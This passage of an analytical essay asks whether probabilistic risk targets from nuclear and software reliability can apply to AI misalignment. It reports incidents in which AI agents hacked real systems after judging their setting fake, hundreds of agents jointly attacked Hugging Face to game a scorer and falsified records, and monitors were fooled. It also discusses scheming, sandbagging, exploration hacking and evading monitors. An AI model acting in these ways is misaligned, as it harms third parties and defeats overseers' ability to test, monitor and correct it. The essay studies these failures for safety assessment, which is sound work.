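In Anthropic's hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they regarded the setting as fake in some way. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. The setting was indeed artificial, so the measured rate may overstate how often the models would harm real targets.

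Apollo Research and OpenAI had found the opposite effect. The difference probably depends on what the model thinks the test is for. A model has a reason to behave if it suspects that its honesty is being tested, but it may conclude that an attack harms nobody if it believes it is in a hacking simulation. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that it always makes a model look safer.

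A developer also cannot rely on asking the model what it believes. During the real incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of steps. Separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real made it write that this might be so in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

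### Seven runs out of how many?

Anthropic also searched its records for other cases, which gives something closer to an observed frequency. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs. After finding a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work. It found no further cases of similar severity.

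Six runs in 141,000 is one in 23,500. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower, although it counts the same six runs plus one more. The larger collection includes much work where such an attack was unlikely or impossible. The lower figure could be a fair estimate of how often these incidents occurred across the whole collection, but it would badly understate the risk for anyone who runs hacking exercises with an open connection.

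Both figures also count only cases that the searches detected. Anthropic tested part of its existing monitoring on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it would have flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the share rose to about 50 percent.

### When 700 agents join in

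The real attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a shared message board and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

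GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate of 12.6 percent is a plausible individual rate for comparison, although about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a different OpenAI model. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 12.6 percent chance of joining, about 151 would have taken part, and the number would nearly always have been between 128 and 174.

The total of 700 is consistent with independence, because agents that each had a 58 percent chance of joining would also produce it. The timing is better evidence against independence. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 percent were taking part when one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and participation then climbed rapidly to over 90 percent. If each agent had joined independently with a constant 20 percent chance, about 107 of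 the 533 would have taken part, but at least 480 did.

The agents influenced each other, although the shared opportunity created by the breakthrough might have been enough to raise each agent's chance of joining to 90 percent, with each then deciding for itself. They had similar tasks, and most ran on the same model. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers, but METR did not have time to check these labels closely. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope and continued partly because of "peers doing it". Agents could also discourage each other. When one asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to data, another objected and the first did not go ahead.

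Either explanation invalidates a calculation that multiplies individual probabilities. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, and no more than 3.5 percent of them joined the attack. A limit of 5 percent per agent would therefore have been met even though hundreds of agents worked together on a break-in. The agents also shared what they learned, and METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

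Decisions within a single run may also be linked. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of cases. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each block of ten steps, it would stop within 500 steps about 94 percent of the time. If the same disposition governed every decision, the figure could stay near 5.5 percent. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

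### Would a capable strategist appear in these figures?

In the incidents so far, models mostly seem to have pursued their assigned tasks too hard. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. When it gave the internal research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. METR traced the Hugging Face attack to the agents trying to pass their tests, and found that they rarely reasoned about escaping human notice. If this reading is right, the behaviour is a systematic failure with triggers that testers can find, such as an impossible task or an unclear boundary. Developers can then measure how often a model fails under each trigger and train it to fail less often.

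The objection is that a model capable of strategic deception would not have shown this misbehaviour in tests. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Nine misbehave in 5 percent of tests because the tasks are hard, and the tenth recognises the tests and behaves well until they are over. If the developer releases the version with the lowest measured rate, it will release the tenth. Better training could explain the zeros for Mythos 5.1 in the sandbox and for Astra in OpenAI's test, but so could a model behaving well only because it recognised the test.

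There is no sign that either model is waiting for a chance to misbehave, and a clean result is not evidence of deception just because a deceptive model would also produce one. But some of the recorded behaviour does depend on who is watching. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic described a question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained records that agents had falsified while developing ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that its results for Astra show the need for audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

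The measured rates are therefore useful for task-driven failures under the conditions tested, but they can't be used to bound what a strategic model might do. Even for task-driven failures, testers have to think of the right conditions. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The model did not need to hide anything for the audits to miss this, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

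## Can a risk target be applied to a degree of belief instead of a frequency?

Test results cannot show how often a strategic model will misbehave in use, but a regulator can still ask how confident an assessor is that it will do no harm. In 1990 the engineer George Apostolakis argued that all probability in safety assessment is degree of belief. On this view, a long record of valve failures is useful as evidence for a belief, and a regulator may also limit the probability that an assessor assigns to events with no record. Ezell and colleagues relied on the same view when they defended the use of attack probabilities. A target for degree of belief might forbid the release of any model that an assessor thinks has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

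Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they know about the coin. Someone who doesn't know whether the coin is fair is also uncertain about that, but can reduce this second uncertainty by tossing the coin many times. Frequency-based targets limit the probability of events that are uncertain in the first way. Whether a particular model is misaligned is uncertain only in the second way, because the model either is misaligned or is not.

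If only a misaligned model would cause the harm, the assessor can split the probability in two:

P(harm) = P(misaligned) × P(harm, given that the model is misaligned).

If a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 10 percent chance of doing harm within a year, the chance of harm that year is 1 percent. Developers may be able to measure part of the second probability, for example by instructing a model to attempt sabotage and counting how often their safeguards stop it, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that the model is misaligned.

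### Ten expected harms, two different risks

Suppose 1,000 unrelated AI systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm this year. Suppose instead that a developer runs 1,000 copies of one model, with a 1 percent chance that all of them cause harm and a 99 percent chance that none do. The table compares the two cases. It also shows what an assessor should learn from a year without harm if they initially thought the chance of harm was equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

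| | Independent systems | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without harm | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Number of harms if there are any | Usually 4 to 17 | 1,000 |
| Belief in the 1 percent figure after a clean year | 1 in 8,500 | 49.8% |

A year without failures nearly rules out the higher figure for the independent systems, but for the copies it amounts to a single trial that would probably have gone well whichever figure was correct.

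A clean year may be stronger or weaker evidence than this, depending on how a misaligned model would behave. If a misaligned model would certainly do noticeable harm in its first year, a clean year shows that the model is not misaligned. If it would have a 10 percent chance of doing noticeable harm each year, a clean year lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10 to 9.1 percent. If it would always wait until the second year, a clean first year provides no evidence. An assessor therefore cannot interpret the record without a view about how the model would act if it were misaligned.

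### How much doubt can a claim carry?

Suppose an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a million. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate what failure probability this belief supports. The expert has said nothing about the other 1 percent, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a system that always fails. If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

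(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1 percent, ten thousand times the claimed limit. Tightening the claim to 10⁻⁹ barely changes the result, because nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt. To support a figure of 10⁻⁹, the expert would need less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the rest of the plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could safely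 treat one in 1,000 as true. By their formula, treating it as true requires 99.91 percent confidence in one in 10,000. Later tests supported one in 1,000 with high confidence, but it had never been clear how confident the regulators needed to be. Bishop and colleagues add that IEC 61508 does not specify the required confidence for its safety integrity levels either.

The formula is conservative by design. If the assessor has good reason to think that the system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands even if the expert is wrong, the supportable figure falls from 1 percent to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a misaligned model, the assessor would need to argue that the damage stays limited even if the model is trying to cause it.

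Treating the 1 percent as a rate is also a mistake. A system that independently failed on 1 percent of demands would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 demands without failing. In the worst case behind the formula, the chance is 99 percent, because the system either always fails or almost never does. Bishop and colleagues therefore warn against compounding their figure over many demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) directly calculates the lowest justified probability of surviving a given number of future demands.

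### What clean tests add

An expert can rarely state a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the rate is below 0.0005". It updates every distribution consistent with those beliefs on the test results and gives the least favourable answer. The table shows the supportable probability of failure per demand that Bishop and colleagues calculate for the 0.0005 limit. In the last column, the expert also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system has no faults.

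| Demands without failure | Expert 90% confident | Expert 99% confident | 99% confident, with a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

The first few tests help most, because they would expose a system that always fails. In the first two columns, the figure cannot fall below 0.0005, because the expert's stated beliefs don't rule out a true rate just under that limit. It can fall further if the expert believes the system may have no faults.

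These results assume that the tests represent real use. A misaligned model that recognises every test could pass them all and then always fail in use. If the developer can't rule out such a model, the failure probability they can support stays at about x + y − xy, however many tests they run.

Dependence between tests can also weaken the evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that under some conservative beliefs, an assessor should eventually become less confident that a system meets a limit as it passes more tests, because the assessor may take the passes as evidence that the system is not quite good enough.

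A regulator who limits a degree of belief also has to say what "95 percent confidence" means. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that classical and Bayesian confidence have "radically different meanings". The 3/n rule gives classical confidence: a system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. This doesn't mean that a system that passes is 95 percent likely to meet the limit. Suppose nine systems in ten fail on average once in 1,000 demands and the tenth never fails. A system that completes 3,000 demands without failure still has a 31 percent chance of being faulty.

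For self-driving vehicles, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation builds confidence. This is a sensible way to release an AI model whose faults would show up early, but it offers little protection against a model that misbehaves only after full deployment.

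### The probability of perfection

The last column of the table included some probability that the system has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby develop this idea for a reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which can shut it down alone. System A is complex and sometimes fails. System B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning it will never have a critical failure however long it runs.

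The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. If an imperfect B is assumed to fail whenever A does, the probability of failure is at most

P(A fails on this demand) × P(B is imperfect).

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it was not for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two faulty programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, whereas whether B is imperfect depends on its whole design, not on which input it receives.

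The assessor's beliefs about A and B may still be linked, for instance if both teams could have misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for such shared causes and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a conservative value. With 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the total is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both systems to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product of the two figures to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

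They also report a rule for combining claims, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident of 10⁻⁴ for A and 90 percent confident of 10⁻⁴ for B can be 85 percent confident of 10⁻⁸ for the pair. Under Bishop and colleagues' formula, however, that confidence supports a failure probability no lower than about 15 percent.

A developer could apply the same argument to a monitoring system (A) and the model's alignment (B). If the monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000 and the model has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned, the product is 10⁻⁵. But a misaligned model can choose the actions that the monitor misses. If it always succeeds, the probability of harm is 1 percent, the same as without the monitor. The assessor therefore needs to know how well the monitor performs against a model that is trying to evade it.

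Evidence for perfection is also harder to obtain for AI. Littlewood and Rushby would rely on a very simple design, a precise specification and mathematical proof, none of which developers have for a large neural network's aims. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead uses the operating experience of similar earlier systems. Earlier AI models could provide that experience, but if they share a training flaw that has not yet caused harm, their good behaviour is weak evidence that the next model will behave well. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Rushby admitted that nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection.

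### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to the safety report itself. A report that gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A now stands for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

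Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure. Bishop and colleagues' formula has the same structure, except that it treats failure as certain if the claim is wrong.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In one of their examples, an influential analysis gave a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, would create a dangerous form of matter. The analysis took about 30 steps, so an error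 rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake. It was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nobody corrected this until the accelerator had been running for five years.

The corrected estimate was lower, at under 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real. The size of Ord and colleagues' adjustment depends on P(X given not A), which they concede is the hardest term to estimate. Still, the report's figure is reliable only if someone can argue that this term is extremely small. That argument is easier to make for a particle accelerator, where most physical theories predict no harm, than for a model that its developers already suspect may be misaligned.

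Several independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues' main test case, gave three arguments that black holes made by the accelerator would not be dangerous. They should evaporate. If they did not, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics suggests they would not. If they could consume the Earth quickly, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars. A developer could similarly combine arguments based on tests, a model's internal workings and external safeguards, but these arguments are not independent if a deceptive model could defeat them all.

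### Whose belief, and how good is it?

Critics object that nobody can check such beliefs. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an assessor is wrong less than once in 1,000 judgements would take about 3,000 judgements with known outcomes, all of them correct. No assessor of AI catastrophes has a record close to this, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions.

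Experts may also differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose the target is 1 percent, and one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent and another at 0.01 percent. Their ordinary average is about 5 percent, which is above the target. Their geometric average, the natural choice for numbers this far apart, is about 0.3 percent, which is below it. The decision then depends on the averaging method, which has nothing to do with the model.

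The assessor is also under pressure to meet the target. Someone whose honest estimate is 2 percent may find reasons to report 0.9 percent, and a year without a failure would be almost equally likely under either figure. Ord and colleagues describe assessors' tendency to reach the answer they want, whether safety or danger, as a likely source of bias in risk assessments. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* argues that writers on catastrophic risk set probabilities too high, assigning "nontrivial" ones to implausible claims without substantial new evidence.

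Defenders reply that a decision implies a probability anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have no alternative to imprecise and contested expert probabilities. If a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a regulator who approves it to maximise expected value is acting as if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 percent. This is a good reason to state the probability explicitly, though it may still be inaccurate.

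Explicit numbers help people see where they disagree, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out, although readers may anchor on them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) predicts that numbers could similarly help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. If two experts agree that a misaligned model has a 50 percent chance of causing harm, but one puts the probability of misalignment at 20 percent and the other at 0.02 percent, they should discuss the evidence about alignment rather than the safeguards.

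The pressure to pass remains. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) considers peer review essential and treats the numbers as a complement to traditional safety methods. Assessors can also give a range instead of a single figure, an alternative that Aven and Zio (2011) discuss. A regulator could apply the target to the top of the range, so that averaging doesn't hide disagreement between experts. But for the two experts above, the top of the range is 10 percent, and one pessimistic expert could block every release.

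### Which targets survive?

A risk target can be applied to a degree of belief if it limits the probability that a specified harm ever happens during a model's use. The aviation target can already be read this way. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a fleet flies about 10 million hours in total, so 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 1 percent chance that a given catastrophic failure ever occurs. An assessor can likewise believe that a single AI model has a 1 percent chance of ever causing a given harm, and evidence could plausibly raise or lower that estimate. But the regulator has to specify the harm because, as *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* stresses, a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event.

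A limit per hour or per query does not work for a degree of belief. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and runs for 10 million hours, dividing the chance by the hours gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which matches the aviation figure. Running the model for twice as long would halve that rate without making anyone safer.

Very small limits fail for a different reason. A regulator can set a limit of 10⁻⁹ on a degree of belief in catastrophe. But an assessor who allows even a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety argument is wrong could meet that limit only by showing that, if the argument is wrong, the probability of catastrophe is still below one in a million.

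A limit of 1 percent per model also does not cap the total risk across models. If the risks are independent, 69 models with a 1 percent risk each have an even chance of producing at least one catastrophe. If the models share a training method, a single flaw could affect them all, and the regulator would need a separate limit on the probability of that flaw.

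## What kinds of risk target have been proposed for AI misalignment?

Researchers who study misalignment have proposed limiting the probability that an AI model ever causes a specified harm. A regulator can set such a limit even if nobody can measure how often the model misbehaves. Researchers have also proposed limits on the model's error rate, its capabilities, and the losses that a risk model predicts.

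### The probability of an unacceptable outcome

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider models that scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue aims their developers did not intend. They break down the probability that such a model causes an unacceptable outcome at any time in its lifecycle:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme).

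The lifecycle includes training and use inside the company. The outcome need not itself be a catastrophe. One example is a model that secretly corrupts its successor's training data.

If the three probabilities are 50, 10 and 2 percent, the risk is 0.1 percent. But Balesni and his co-authors think the science behind the middle term is too immature to be a core part of a safety case. A cautious developer would set that term to 1, as physical protection analysts do with an attack probability they cannot estimate, and the risk would rise to 1 percent. If the model can clearly scheme, the first term is also 1 and the risk is 2 percent. To get back to 0.1 percent, the developer would have to show that the safeguards have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of failing over the model's lifecycle. If the model made 100 independent attempts, each could have only about a one-in-100,000 chance of success.

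Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument but do not fill in the numbers, which they expect would be badly calibrated with current methods. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for more capable models. It wrote that a safety case should ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model, but it set no target because this would depend on information it did not yet have. It also gave no probabilities for the steps of its arguments. It thought none of the sketches fully succeeded.

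One of Anthropic's sketches includes a rough stopping rule. Monitors check the model's internal activity for patterns associated with, for example, an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these patterns appear more than "a handful of times" in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. This rule is easy to apply, but it limits the number of warnings rather than the probability of harm, and it works only if the monitors can detect dangerous reasoning.

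Later papers have developed the arguments further but have not settled on a figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each claim it depends on. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99 percent confident in each, the probability that all ten hold is only about 90 percent. To be 99.9 percent confident in the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 99.99 percent confident in each claim.

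### The share of actions that go wrong

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, aim for a limit on the model's error rate. In debate training, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and the decision of a human or simulated human judge determines their rewards. If honesty is the winning strategy, training should make the model mostly honest.

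The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research for its developer in an isolated data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the operators then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps this share below a limit, ε (epsilon).
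4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The limit ε resembles a frequency-based target, but it would come mainly from a theory of how training works rather than from counting failures. A low error rate is also not enough if the model can choose where its errors fall. Buhl and her co-authors consider a model that schemes to cause harm exactly where the judges cannot detect it. They therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect and ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to sabotage the research.

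Suppose each run consists of 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1 percent, and sabotage takes 25 bad actions in one run. There are then ten bad actions per run on average, but the risk of sabotage depends on how they are distributed across runs.

| How the errors fall | Average error rate | Runs with at least 25 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, by chance | 0.1% | About 1 in 21,000 |
| The model saves them for chosen runs | 0.1% | Up to 40% |
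| No run may contain more than ten | At most 0.1% | None |

In the second row, the model makes 25 errors in each of 400 runs out of 1,000 and none in the other 600. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit that holds within every run and a guarantee that the model cannot carry progress from one run to the next.

Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to keep the runs separate. They acknowledge that an agent might interfere with a reset, and that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating. Z is also uncertain, because it comes from experts' judgement of what a capable saboteur could do, much as a nuclear regulator has to judge which attackers a plant should be able to stop. The agent may need fewer bad actions if continued training makes it more capable.

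The argument fails if a single action could cause a disaster. ε would have to be about one in ten million to keep the chance of any error in 10,000 actions below one in 1,000. Continued training would not help, because the harm would occur before anyone could correct the model. Buhl and her co-authors accept that their third and fourth claims do not hold in such settings. They hope developers could instead hold a debate on each proposed action before the model takes it.

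The first claim also has a gap, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. The paper concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. The argument is still useful to a regulator because it shows that an acceptable error rate depends on the combined damage the remaining errors could do.

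### Risk modelled from scenarios

Murray and colleagues estimate the harm itself, with a method adapted from nuclear and other engineering risk assessments. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a success.
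3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI assistance.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, which at present are mostly scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to obtain, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds a certain amount.

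Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 60 groups, ten attempts per group and an 8 percent success rate, the expected damage rises to $96 million a year. In the risk model, the $76 million increase would count as damage from AI.

The experts estimate separately, discuss their estimates, and then revise them without having to agree. To check how well experts review the estimates made without AI, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario by 20 to 65 percentage points. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was weak because it involved only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. It shows that an expert can recognise an implausible estimate, but not that the remaining estimates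 are accurate.

The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. They believe it also applies to loss of control over AI, which likewise involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm, though they note that these scenarios have no baseline without AI. A greater difficulty is that the method has no separate term for the model's own intentions. Benchmarks give experts evidence of a model's capabilities but little evidence of whether it will try to cause harm.

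An expert could account for the model's intentions when estimating the number of attempts. But an average would hide the difference between a small chance of many attempts and a steady rate of single attempts, as it would with copies of one model. A risk assessment therefore has to keep the probability of misalignment separate from the number of attempts a misaligned model would make.

Murray and colleagues describe a related proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that does include a factor for whether someone misuses a capability once it exists. It rates likelihood in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. These suit the available evidence better than precise figures, but someone still has to decide which band a model's intentions belong in.

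Murray and his co-authors also acknowledge that they do not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Cox criticised terrorism analysts for ignoring this correlation. The method also does not yet give a total risk to compare with a regulator's limit, because each scenario needs so much detail that the researchers can model only some of them.

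All the scenarios also depend on the same benchmark scores, so if a model deliberately does badly on the benchmarks, every estimate will be too low. Suppose an assessor calculates a 1 percent annual risk from a model's scores, but the scores have a 5 percent chance of being deceptive, in which case the annual risk is 40 percent. The overall risk is then about 3 percent, two thirds of it from possible deception. Murray and his co-authors expect that once analysts include this possibility explicitly, it will dominate every other quantity in the calculation.

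### What the model is able to do

Like an attack potential rating, a limit on capability does not require an estimate of how often an attempt will occur. Balesni and colleagues describe two such "inability" arguments. A developer might show that the model lacks the reasoning or situational awareness to scheme, or that it could not cause an unacceptable outcome by scheming even if nobody tried to stop it.

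In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose what developers should report about models they use inside the company. They organise the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means covers whether the model has the skills to cause harm and to do so covertly. The evidence includes benchmark scores, the share of the company's own programming tasks that the model can complete, and its ability to recognise tests, break into computers, persuade people and hide its reasoning. They expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to be the most likely to weaken as models improve, and they think arguments about motive will matter most in the long run.

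A model's failure on a capability test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, can fail a test of a skill it has. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill, and a test reveals the skill 95 percent of the time when the model tries. If the model fails, the probability that it has the skill falls to about 5 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a skilled model would fail on purpose, the probability falls only to about 13 percent, and even a perfect test could not bring it below 9 percent. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model makes the same choice every time.

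To detect sandbagging, Anthropic suggested reading transcripts of failed attempts to see whether the model made a real attempt at the task, training the model on the test tasks, and comparing models of different sizes, since a sudden drop in a larger model's score would be suspicious. It also described an experiment in which researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it treats its situation as either a test or unmonitored use. A model that sandbags should do better in the second case. Anthropic's sketch gave a favourable result for this experiment, but the result was hypothetical. According to Delaney and colleagues, by 2026 Anthropic had included checks for sandbagging in a 24-hour review before it began using its Mythos Preview model internally.

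These checks are worthwhile, but a sufficiently capable model might defeat some of them. It could fail a task on purpose while appearing to try, or use exploration hacking to resist training on the test tasks. A developer could avoid the problem by showing that the model cannot scheme at all, but Anthropic calls this a "recursive challenge" because the evidence would also come from capability tests.

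The argument can still hold for a weak model despite this circularity. If a model fails at simple planning in many different settings, including those where it would gain from succeeding, it is unlikely to be hiding the ability to deceive its developers consistently. The argument is much less convincing for the leading models of 2026, some of which recognise tests and have worked together on break-ins. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues already thought leading models were close to having the reasoning that scheming requires.

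### What safety engineers would change

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of this work from a safety engineering viewpoint. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice behind it. AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model on the grounds that tests found no serious problem. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and tests are only part of the evidence.

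Developers would start the safety case before development and maintain it until the system is retired. They would list the hazards, eliminate those they could, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They would record each hazard and what they had done about it, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

Feakins and his co-authors give the example of a model that may learn about dangerous weapons from its training data. They assume that the developer cannot remove all of this information because there is too much data. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then trains it to reason about safety rules as a further protection. The risk owner has to accept any side effects, such as a greater tendency to flatter users. For deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's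 aims, they outline a safety case with separate evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring.

The criticism is fair for safety cases that rely mainly on pre-release tests, but less fair for some others. Balesni and colleagues include harm during training and internal use, and the debate sketch depends on how developers train the model. Evidence from development is especially valuable for a model that might behave well only in tests. But developers do not yet know which training decisions prevent misalignment, whereas aerospace engineers have long experience of which designs fail.

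Feakins and colleagues also suggest standards for AI modelled on safety integrity levels. They see a possible counterpart in the capability levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use to decide which safeguards a model needs. Such standards could make developers' practices easier to compare. But they would not provide a failure rate for misalignment, just as following the methods for a safety integrity level does not establish a failure rate for software.

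They also suggest that a developer might accept as residual risk the covert actions that remained after OpenAI and Apollo Research's training. But the rate of those actions was measured in tests and may differ from the rate in use.

Human extinction poses a further problem for risk assessment because, if analysts treat its severity as infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. Feakins et al. turn to a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer may stop reducing a risk when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. The rule is practical for ordinary hazards, but it doesn't resolve infinite severity, because no cost is excessive compared with an infinite loss. The developer has to give the loss a finite value or set a separate limit on its probability.

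### What regulators and companies require

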